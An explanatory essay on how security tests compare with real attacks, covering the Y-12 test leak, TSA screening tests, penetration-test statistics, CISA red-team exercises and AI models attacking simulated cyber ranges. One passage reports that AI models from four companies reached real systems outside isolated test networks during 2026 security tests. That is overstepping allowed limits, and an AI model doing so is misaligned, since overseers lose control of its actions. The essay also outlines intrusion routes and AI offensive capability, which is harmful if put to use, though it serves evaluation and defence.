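Wackenhut's employees defended Y-12 in the 2003 test, which they had also helped plan in detail. The company's fee depended in part on how the department rated its performance. The Inspector General recommended asking whether one contractor should do both jobs, and putting stronger barriers between the planners and the guards.

Barriers would prevent leaks, but a planner who knows where the guards are weak can still choose scenarios that avoid those places. The test will then make the guards look better than they are, even if it surprises all of them. A planner who does not know the site may write scenarios that are dangerous to act out or make no sense there, so departments keep asking contractors, who have the local knowledge, for help.

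The same difficulty came up again a month after the break-in, when the Office of Health, Safety and Security began a thorough inspection of Y-12 that included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2012, the night before guards were due to take the test, an inspector found a copy of it, with the answers, in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) explains how the copy got there. The inspection office had emailed the encrypted test to "trusted agents" at NNSA and at B&W, the company that ran the plant, and asked them to check that the questions suited Y-12. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, by then called WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent. He passed it to two officers. One described it at a daily meeting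 as a set of revised "job knowledge questions" and sent it to the shift captains as a study aid. From there it spread to lieutenants and ordinary guards.

Everyone involved denied meaning to cheat. The inspectors had no direct evidence of intent, but they found the denials hard to believe because the document was clearly marked as a test. The officer who sent it to the captains had warned them that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. The company's response to the investigation included a version of his email without that warning. He said he had edited the email because he feared people would misunderstand him, then decided not to use the edited version but printed it by accident. The inspectors could not determine whether this was true, and the company dismissed him.

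NNSA blamed the leak on a contractor official who had abused his position as a trusted agent. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General accepted that this control had failed but saw weak federal oversight as a deeper cause. The government's security official at Y-12 had also received the test, and told the inspectors that it was not his role to comment on it. The inspection office said it had to ask contractors to review such tests because federal officials at many sites knew too little about guard operations. A senior B&W official said he had handled test material in a similar way at another high-security site, so other leaks may have gone undiscovered. At Y-12, the inspectors rewrote the test before anyone took it. The Office of Inspector General later testified that the same weaknesses in oversight had contributed to both the leak and the break-in.

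### Failed airport tests with no attack

At Y-12, good ratings preceded a break-in. The opposite happened at US airports, where screeners did terribly on a test but no successful attack is known to have followed. On 1 June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). In one attempt, an investigator set off a metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

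The figure comes from officials who had been briefed on the results. Government officials also confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The results are classified, so the department has never published the figure. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, its Inspector General, Roth (2015), said publicly only that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. He also corrected ABC's report of dozens of airports, saying his staff had tested eight.

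If the figure is right, the screeners caught about 4% of the items. If the 70 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the screeners' true detection rate under those conditions is about 1% to 12%. This test avoided the faults of those at Y-12 because the screeners did not know about it and it covered the technology, the procedures and the staff together.

In 2013 the head of the TSA, John Pistole, objected to earlier tests, telling Congress that the testers were like "super terrorists", who knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide things as no real terrorist could. This objection does not fit the 2015 tests well. Roth testified that the auditors who carried them out had no special knowledge or training.

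Yet in the years that followed, no passenger is publicly known to have blown up an airliner with a bomb carried through a US checkpoint, most plausibly because hardly anyone tried. The TSA was screening more than 1.8 million passengers a day, or about 650 million a year. If only one in 100 million had carried a working bomb, there would have been six or seven attempts a year, and nearly all would have got through if screeners missed bombs as often as they did in the tests.

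The agency made changes after the tests, but these are unlikely to explain the lack of attacks. When investigators tested the checkpoints again in 2017, the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to a source who spoke to ABC News (Security Sales & Integration, *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*, 2017). Screening may still have deterred some attackers, since even a small chance of arrest matters to someone who has spent months on a plot. Terrorists also remained interested in aircraft. In October 2015 a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner after it took off from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 224 people on board.

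## Penetration tests compared with breaches

Attempts to blow up airliners are rare, but people break into computer networks every day. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches reported to Verizon by insurers, police forces, forensic firms and others. Penetration testers have published enough results to compare with these breaches. The comparison is rough because neither the tests nor the breaches are random samples, but it covers far more cases than comparing a single exercise with the single event that followed it.

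### How testers and attackers get in

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests government bodies and companies that run essential services such as water and power. In the year to September 2023, CISA and the Coast Guard carried out 143 "risk and vulnerability assessments", which are a kind of penetration test. According to a CISA text that ICR360 reposted, each lasts two weeks. In the first week the testers attack from the internet, and in the second they start from inside the network, to see what an intruder or a disloyal employee could do.

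CISA (2024) reported that the testers succeeded most often by using valid accounts, such as an administrator's account with its default password or a former employee's account that was still active. Phishing, in which a deceptive email gets someone to open a harmful link or file, came second. The attackers in Verizon's data relied much more on software flaws than the testers did.

| Way in | CISA's tests, October 2022 to September 2023 | Verizon's breaches, October 2024 to November 2025 |
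|---|---|---|
| Valid or stolen accounts | 41% | 13% |
| Phishing | about 40% | 16% |
| Flaws in software | under 10% | 31% |
| Pretexting (a false story, often told by phone) | not listed | 6% |

CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) calls each method's percentage a success rate, but the percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the successes. They fit a total of 327 successes exactly, 135 of them (41%) with valid accounts. If the testers counted each method at most once per assessment, valid accounts worked in about 93% of the 145 assessments (135 ÷ 145). A client who read 41% as the method's chance of working would then have underestimated that chance by more than half.

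Part of the difference between the two columns comes from timing. Verizon's 2024 edition, which covers roughly the same months as CISA's tests, attributed only about 15% of breaches to software flaws. The share rose to 20% the following year and then to 31%. Security Point Break (2026) notes that stolen accounts fell recently partly because Verizon began to count pretexting separately. Even together, stolen accounts and pretexting make up only 19% of breaches.

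CISA's category of valid accounts also seems to mix breaking into a network with what attackers do once inside. CISA gives the example of cracking stored passwords to take over administrators' accounts, which worked in 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments. Someone who can copy a network's stored passwords usually already has access to the network.

Another cause is the way attackers choose their targets. Suppose one network in fifty runs a program with a newly discovered flaw. A tester assigned to a single network has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and will usually get in with a weak password instead. A criminal gang that scans 10,000 networks for the flaw will find about 200 vulnerable ones. The flaw could cause many breaches while appearing in few test reports, even if the testers were just as able to exploit it.

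CISA says its teams also look for the easiest way in that will not disrupt the client's work, and that they avoid malicious software. Trying to exploit a flaw can crash a server, which logging in with a password rarely does. The agency compares its teams to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that also works by hand with tools already on the network. The tests therefore imitate patient spies better than they imitate extortionists, but ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied.

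CISA warns readers on its *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* page not to treat the results as a rigorous statistical picture of the sectors it tests. Some readers have mistaken the tests for real attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers had used valid accounts in two out of five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure that year, but those intrusions were tests carried out by CISA and Coast Guard staff.

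Testers therefore find weaknesses of the kinds attackers use, but the proportions in their reports are a poor guide to which kind will cause the next breach. A company that divided its security budget according to CISA's percentages would probably have spent too little on software updates.

### Which flaws attackers exploit

Penetration test reports often list dozens of flaws, and a client who cannot fix them all at once needs to know which ones attackers will try. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, cite an estimate that only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. The true share may be somewhat higher, since researchers can count only detected attacks.

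When attackers exploit such a low share of flaws, it is risky to judge a defence by how many it covers. Woods and Seymour discuss an earlier analysis of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic precautions. The researchers in that analysis drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand and found that 137 could affect at least one of four imaginary companies. The precautions dealt with 98.5% of these, at least partly, which leaves about two. But if attackers exploit only 5%, they would use about seven of the 137. If the two remaining flaws were among those seven, the precautions would stop five attacks out of seven, or 71%.

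The researchers also assumed that companies install updates promptly. In Verizon's data, organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair was 43 days.

Most testers rank flaws by a standard severity score, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much harm would follow. In 2014 Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci examined how well this score picks out the flaws that attackers use. Using the case-control method from medicine, they compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that had no recorded attack. They found that repairing a flaw merely because it had a high score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a much better sign that attackers would use a flaw, and the sale of an attack tool on the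 black market was better still. A tester who marks a flaw as critical may therefore be right about the harm it could do and still give the client the wrong order of repairs.

Some testers discover flaws that nobody has reported before. How urgent these are depends on how soon someone else will discover them. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for such flaws. They estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a collection within a year. At a steady rate, that would come to 44% after ten years (1 − 0.943¹⁰). The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15 to 20% are rediscovered within a year. Repeat discoveries are probably more common in those programs because many people search them for flaws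 and report what they find. The owners of a private collection may also have kept the flaws that were hardest to find.

Both estimates date from 2017, before people used capable AI models to look for flaws. Verizon's analysts wrote in 2026 that they saw early signs of this practice's growing impact. If many people run similar models over the same code, they will presumably find the same flaws more often and sooner. The 2017 estimates would then be too low to rely on, though nobody has measured by how much.

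### Whether testing reduces breaches

Clients pay for penetration tests hoping to suffer fewer breaches, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that compared security measures with the harm organisations had suffered from real attackers. They extracted 128 variables from these studies and ranked the measures that came up repeatedly, but penetration testing does not appear in the ranking.

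The most effective measures were ones that a penetration test might prompt. Reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a network that an outsider can reach, ranked first, and installing updates quickly ranked second. In a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off services they did not need, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. Those that controlled administrators' accounts more tightly, the next best measure, were 2.92 times less likely to make one. A penetration test can help a company do both, if somebody acts on the report.

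The closest thing to direct evidence on testing concerns tests of incident response plans rather than penetration tests. A 2023 IBM study linked 26 factors to the cost of a data breach, and having and testing an incident response plan was among the three that reduced the cost most. The study covered only the cost of breaches that had already happened, so it cannot show that testing prevents them.

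Most of these studies only compare organisations that take a precaution with those that do not, and careful organisations are likely to do many things at once. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and suffer a breach in 5% of years, while the other half are careless and suffer one in 15%. Suppose also that 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones commission penetration tests, and that the tests do nothing at all. The breach rates would be

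tested: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 15% = 7%

untested: 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 15% = 13%

An insurer would find that tested companies had little more than half as many breaches, and could easily credit the tests.

Woods and Seymour found a sign of this effect in a study of ransomware victims. Of the victims that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, 69% had paid the ransom, compared with 81% of the others. Multi-factor authentication does not help anyone restore locked files, so the likelier explanation is that organisations that had adopted it were better run in general and had better ways to recover.

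The bias can also go the other way. Financial companies invest heavily in security but are often victims, because criminals target companies with money. One study of web hosting companies found that the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as fraudulent websites on their machines. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. This kind of exposure affects how often attackers try.

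The unit of comparison also matters. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but it was the least effective of the eleven measures in Marsh's study of whole organisations, with a figure of 1.44. Both results could be right, because a company may protect most of its accounts but leave out a few, and an intruder needs only one. Y-12's ratings had a similar weakness, because good alarms did not make the whole site secure.

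Commercial interests also make the evidence harder to interpret. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product fails. Brokers such as Marsh earn money from cyber insurance, though none of the insurance studies examined whether insurance works. Woods and Seymour were somewhat reassured that the most effective measures were chores, which are hard to sell. That argument would be less reassuring if a company that sells penetration tests published a study recommending more of them.

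Convincing evidence that penetration testing reduces breaches would have to come from an experiment in which a large group of similar organisations agreed to be tested in random order. None of the 18 studies did this. The case for penetration testing therefore rests mainly on the reasonable belief that fixing a vulnerability makes a system harder to break into.

### A certificate two months before the breach

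In September 2013, the American retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard. On 12 November, intruders entered its network using a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had access to one of Target's systems. Over the following weeks, they stole the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

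The certificate came from a compliance audit, not a penetration test. An auditor checks that the company meets each requirement on a list. The card industry's list includes a yearly penetration test, so the auditor would normally have checked that one had taken place. That check does not establish how hard the testers tried or whether they started from a contractor's account.

After the breach, Target hired consultants from Verizon to attack its network. The journalist Brian Krebs, who obtained their confidential report, wrote in 2015 that once they were inside, nothing stopped them from reaching the cash registers. They once reached the registers in one store through a deli scale in another. An audit and a penetration test of the same company, months apart, had led to opposite conclusions. But the consultants had an advantage over anyone testing before the breach, because they knew that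 intruders had already reached the registers.

Card companies have sometimes defended the standard by pointing out that no breached company was found to have been compliant at the time of its breach. Investigators can nearly always find a requirement that the victim failed to meet, so this defence makes the standard impossible to refute, a problem much like the one Herley complained about. It also makes a certificate useless as a forecast, since a company learns only after a breach whether its certificate was valid.

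A penetration test that found nothing would have been better evidence than the certificate, but it could have missed the same breach for several reasons. The first is that a client can authorise an attack on its own network but generally not on its suppliers', and the intruders began with a supplier. Verizon counted third-party involvement in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 report. That figure includes flaws in other companies' software, which a test of the client may well reveal, so the share that a tester couldn't reach is smaller.

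Testers also run out of time, whereas an intruder can wait months for an employee to make a mistake. CISA's assessments allow one week for attacks from outside, and the commercial contracts in Rapid7's survey were for 150 hours at most.

Some methods are off limits however long the test lasts. No client would let a tester lock up all its files, for example, so a penetration test cannot show how a company would recover from ransomware.

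Finally, the network changes after the testers leave. Suppose that serious new flaws appear on a company's network at random, four times a year on average, and that each stays open for 43 days, the median repair time in Verizon's data. There is a 54% chance that no flaw is open during a two-week test, in which case even testers who catch every open flaw would find none. But there is a 98% chance that at least one new flaw appears over the following year. The company could infer almost nothing about the year ahead from the clean result, even though it was correct. More frequent tests would help, but in this example the company would gain more by repairing flaws faster.

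### A hole left by an earlier test

CISA also runs red-team exercises, which last longer than its two-week assessments. CISA (2023) described one at a large organisation whose defences it considered mature. The team still moved between several of the organisation's sites and reached computers next to its most sensitive systems. CISA (2024) described a no-notice test of a federal agency, in which the team imitated a foreign state's hackers and went undetected throughout the first phase. Once it had achieved its goals, the team began to use the tools of less skilled attackers to attract the defenders' attention. This helps to show how clumsy an intruder has to be before anyone notices.

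The most detailed account, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes a three-month exercise at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The team started with no inside knowledge and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee opened two harmful files, but a security measure unknown to the team blocked both. If the test had ended there, the team would have reported that the organisation had resisted the attack.

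Instead the team searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found an old program with a known, unpatched flaw. On the same server it found a web shell, a hidden program that lets anyone who finds it run commands on the server. The organisation's staff had not known it was there. They thought it was probably left over from a programme that invited outside researchers to find and report flaws, although CISA's summary describes it as left over from a third party's security assessment.

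If they were right, an earlier test had made the network less secure. Different people also often find the same weakness. Here, the organisation's own security staff had already reported the flaw in the old program, but its leaders had given the repair a low priority. It is not known whether a criminal had also found the web shell.

The team used this server to reach a shared folder with the files of hundreds of users, which contained passwords and digital keys. Within a week it had established itself on four more servers, and after about two weeks it controlled the machine that manages accounts across the organisation's Windows network. CISA calls this a full compromise of the domain, since whoever controls that machine can get into nearly every Windows computer connected to it. The team then reached several sensitive business systems but found no way into the network that controls physical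 equipment.

The organisers intervened several times, and not always in favour of the same side. CISA considered the vulnerability so dangerous that it told the organisation immediately. The defenders started looking for intruders only after that warning, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have noticed the intrusion by themselves. They took the website offline but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they removed the red team from all but four machines.

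The trusted agents, insiders who knew about the test, then agreed with the team that the defenders should stand down, which meant reporting what they saw but no longer blocking it. The reason was similar to the one for refloating the ships in Millennium Challenge, since more could be learned from the exercise if the attackers stayed in. But anything the team reached afterwards shows only what intruders could do against defenders who had stopped resisting. The team had already got into some of the sensitive systems before the stand-down, so that part of the result does not depend on it.

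The trusted agents also stepped in when the defenders noticed someone using a powerful key at unusual times, and explained that this was part of the test. CISA writes that in a real attack the organisation would have had to shut down the server, which would have seriously disrupted its business. The test therefore understated the damage of a real intrusion, and the early warning may have made the defenders look more alert than they were.

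### Two organisations and one style of attack

In August 2026, CISA reported on two red-team exercises it had run at the same time with similar methods, one at Organisation A, which provides government services, and one at Organisation B, which supplies water. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the team gained full control of the domain at both organisations and also reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. Judged by this result alone, the two would seem equally insecure.

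At A, the team found a web application that still had its default passwords. It used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. It then used passwords stored in readable form and badly configured permissions to reach three sensitive systems. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that the team also read the security staff's email and recorded what they typed, to make sure they suspected nothing. The organisation learned of the attack when CISA told it.

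A's security software had raised alarms about the team, but also thousands of false ones, many with a higher severity rating. In one case analysts looked at a real alert, could not work out who was responsible for the machine, and dismissed the alert as false. They had no written procedure for passing on a suspicion and little authority to act on one. A also had several security centres, which used different tools and could not see what the others saw. The guards at Y-12 had similar trouble with nuisance alarms and divided responsibilities.

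B's staff did far better. The team persuaded three employees to click on a malicious link, but the security centre cut off their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*). The team tried again with help from IT staff who knew about the test, and failed again. Trusted agents then gave the team access to an ordinary computer, as if nobody had noticed the phishing. Testers call this an "assume breach" exercise.

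From that computer, the team found a readable password for a powerful account and took over the domain. In the cloud, it gained access to every employee's mailbox. B's staff detected some of this activity, but only after the team had broken in. The team also reached a machine on the edge of the water-control network. That machine could not connect to the internet, so the team could not control it remotely, and the security centre isolated it. The team never entered the control systems themselves.

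The chance that an attack on such an organisation succeeds has two parts:

P(full compromise) = P(foothold lasts) × P(full compromise, given a lasting foothold)

The team passed both stages unaided at organisation A, but at B it failed the first and the organisers let it skip to the second. CISA fully compromised both organisations, but the compromise of B is evidence only about the second stage. A network with no defenders, like many of those built to test AI systems, could not have distinguished the two organisations.

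B's second failure may still be important. If its staff catch 90% of footholds, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and would then find the same readable password. Three quick responses do not prove that the staff catch 90% of footholds. Even if the three workstations had been independent tests, which they were not, catching all three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

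CISA attributes the difference between A and B to people and procedures, and the details support this. Both networks had serious weaknesses, including the same gap in the controls on cloud applications, and both security centres received alerts, but only B's staff acted on them. The attacks were similar but not identical. The emails at A came from an internal address, which employees are more likely to trust. This probably did not decide the outcome, because B's staff reacted to the harmful program running on the workstations, not to the email, but two cases are too few to rule it out.

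The two exercises also cannot show that water companies are better defended than government bodies, as the headline of Starks's article might suggest. One organisation from each sector is too small a sample, and neither was chosen at random. Organisations volunteer for these tests, so they may be unusually careful or worried. CISA also publishes few of its red-team exercises, and it presumably published these two because the contrast between them was instructive. It would be more useful for judging risk to know how often its teams meet organisations like A and like B. In its earlier report, CISA did say that its teams often gain access to the system that manages accounts, and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively.

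A real breach provides some independent support for the red-team result at A. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that hackers got into a US federal agency through a flaw, public for weeks, in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps. The agency's security software raised alerts, but CISA found that nobody had reviewed them continuously. The hackers got in differently from the red team, which fits the wider mismatch between tests and breaches, but the defenders failed in much the same way. The agency had never tested its plan for responding to an attack, and it had no clear procedure for giving access to the outside experts it called in, which delayed their help.

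## AI systems on simulated networks

The two organisations in CISA's 2026 report differed mainly in whether anyone acted on the alarms. Most tests of AI systems as hackers have no defenders to respond to alarms. Evaluators give a model a simulated network, a goal and a budget, and record how far it gets. Between April and December 2026, the strongest models went from solving one such network in three of ten attempts to solving a much harder one in every completed run. The test conditions differed from those of a real attack in ways that raised some scores and lowered others.

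### Building and scoring a range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, began testing the hacking skills of AI models in 2023. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. Each task covers a single skill, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps on many computers. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 computers in four sections, with vulnerabilities that experts arranged into a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

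The model starts with an intruder's access to the network. It works alone, running commands and reading the results, until it finishes or uses up its budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In 2026, a run that used the full budget cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. Organisers try to isolate such networks from the outside world, but models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

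AISI counts the steps a model completes in each run and the number of runs that reach the end. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. A full run has 32 steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. AISI did not state whether the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests were on.

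The step count measures progress even when no model can finish, but it does not show why a model stopped. AISI notes that a model may lack the skill for one step or be unable to sustain a long plan. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure was no evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

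A small gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that usually fails to finish the range into one that almost always succeeds. If a model had the same independent chance *q* of getting through each of the 32 steps, it would finish the range with probability *q*³². A model with *q* = 96.3% would finish 30% of the time, one with 99% would finish 72% of the time, and one with 99.9% would finish 97% of the time. Real steps are not equally hard, so these figures are only illustrative.

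Ten attempts are too few to estimate a completion rate precisely. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true completion rate on that simulated network alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37% of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

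AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that its performance against well-defended ones was uncertain.

### A range with no planted route

For its next test, AISI wanted a network that would be hard to break into, so it spent five months on Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders did not plant any vulnerabilities. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered groups of Windows computers, for corporate work, management and research. Their protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each computer that detects and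 blocks attacks. The model started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no account there. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research computers.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

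Chance is unlikely to explain these scores, since twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if the true success rate on this range were below 78%. How far the result holds for real companies depends on the test conditions, which AISI disclosed. The table lists the main conditions, with the likely direction of each one's effect in the second column. These directions are judgements, because the runs combined all the conditions.

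| Condition on Zero Energy | Likely effect compared with an attack on a real company |
|---|---|
| Model's safeguards disabled | Raised success compared with the version the public can use |
| Automatic protection, but no person or AI responding to intrusions | Raised success |
| Router error that opened a way to protected services | Raised success |
| A Windows security feature switched off for technical reasons | Raised success, where companies use the feature |
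| No updates from September 2026 or later | Raised success, except compared with companies that are slow to update |
| No real users, and no clutter of old systems | Lowered success, since both are common sources of weakness |
| Small network without cloud services | Unclear |
| No human help, and room for better tools and larger budgets | Lowered success |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was missing at least ten weeks of updates. The organisations in Verizon's data were also slow to repair known flaws, so this gave the attacker less of an unrealistic advantage than it might seem.

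The router error matters more. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's outer machines first, but the error let them skip this step and reach protected services and the computers that manage accounts. The result therefore shows that the models could take over the research computers from a favourable position inside the network, much as CISA's team did at Organisation B after trusted agents gave it an ordinary computer, but not that they could have got past the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the error did not make the remaining steps easy.

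A failure is also harder to interpret when a network has no planted route. The Last Ones has one, so a model that fails there has missed a route that certainly exists. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, nobody could have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure. But the newer models succeeded, which showed that a route existed and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it.

### Adding defenders

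Zero Energy had software that could block attacks but no staff to investigate what it reported, so it was closer to Organisation A than to Organisation B. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and their colleagues have tried to supply the missing defenders with AI agents that strengthen a network's defences, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. In their first experiments, on three kinds of simulated network, these agents cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55%. The follow-up paper, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a cut *by* 0–55%. That would be a much weaker result, and it does not fit with the defenders stopping the attackers completely on several networks.

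In the follow-up, Balassone and colleagues gave the attacker instructions modelled on five real government-linked hacking groups. They ran each of the five versions once against each of two defending models on each of two simulated networks, for a total of 20 experiments. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, and each experiment lasted about six hours. On the business network, the attackers won all ten experiments and took over between 2 and 12 computers each time. On the military network, the defenders repelled the attack or held it to a stalemate all ten times.

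The winner depended only on the network. The same side won all ten runs on each one, regardless of the attacker's instructions or the choice of defender. Ten out of ten would normally be strong evidence, but the runs on each network share whatever made that network easy or hard. The study is therefore closer to a sample of two than of twenty for estimating how often an AI defender would protect a real organisation.

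Every experiment included a defender, so there are no undefended runs to show how much the defender contributed. On the military network, the defender may have contributed less than the score suggests. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military range completely, compared with 4 hours for a business one. An attacker with five and a half hours might not have come close to a complete takeover even without a defender. However, a compromise required control of only three computers, which is much less than a complete takeover. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. Their argument is reasonable for the attacker they used, but it may not hold for a more persistent one.

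That attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which was not the strongest model when the paper came out in June 2026, since Mythos Preview had beaten it on AISI's range in April. The time limit of five and a half hours would also have hidden much of what the Astra models can do. On Zero Energy, at least half of each Astra model's successful runs took longer than 15 hours, so they would have ended as stalemates under that limit. None of the experiments tested a model as strong as the Astra models against an active defender.

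Defensive tools can also help an attacker. In eight of the ten experiments on the business network, the attackers took control of the program that the defender used to manage the computers. Security software often has wide powers over the machines it protects, so adding it to a range can make attacks easier as well as harder. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the results because one of the two defending models is its product.

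The defenders in these experiments used free, open-source security tools that follow rules set by an operator. Large companies mostly buy commercial products, which increasingly choose their own responses. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) used one of these products, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a network of eight computers. They wanted to compare two AI agents that adjust the product's settings, one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a small security model from Cisco. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration tester sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai, rather than a leading general-purpose model.

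Early trials repeatedly produced almost no data. Alarms from previous runs had accumulated until the product rated the computers as high-risk. It then suspended accounts, disconnected machines and blocked the attacker's actions before there was anything to measure. Prinos and Brush solved this by clearing the alarms and lifting the restrictions after every experiment. This was the right decision for comparing settings, because each test has to begin from the same state. But it favours the attacker when the results are used to predict real attacks, because a company that has just caught an intruder would normally still be on alert for a second attempt.

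The product's automatic behaviour also changed during the evaluation. Campbell and Stanley's warning about changes in the measuring instrument applies here, since a setting may seem to work better only because the product around it has changed. Evaluators could avoid this by freezing the defences, but then they would be testing against a product that no customer uses. Prinos and Brush regard such lessons, rather than their scores, as the main contribution of the work.

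A range without ordinary users makes a defender's job easier because it produces few false alarms. The defender can treat almost anything odd as an attack, like the guards in a mock assault at Y-12. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of company security centres, where analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. An AI defender that does well on such a range may do much worse when almost every alarm is false.

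### Known flaws, fresh flaws and real software

The age of the vulnerabilities in a test matters, as do the defences around them. If a flaw has been public for a while, a model's training data may include descriptions of how to exploit it. A high score could then reflect memory rather than an ability to work out something new.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because it was worried about contaminated training data, OpenAI then assembled 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch by the Italian company noze.

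Chance cannot explain the drop from 100% to 39%. Even if each of the 20 flaws counts as a single independent observation, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. But memory may not account for the whole drop. Many people search V8 for weaknesses, and its developers keep adding protections, so recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Separating the effect of memory from that of difficulty would require old and new flaws that are equally hard to exploit, which nobody can guarantee.

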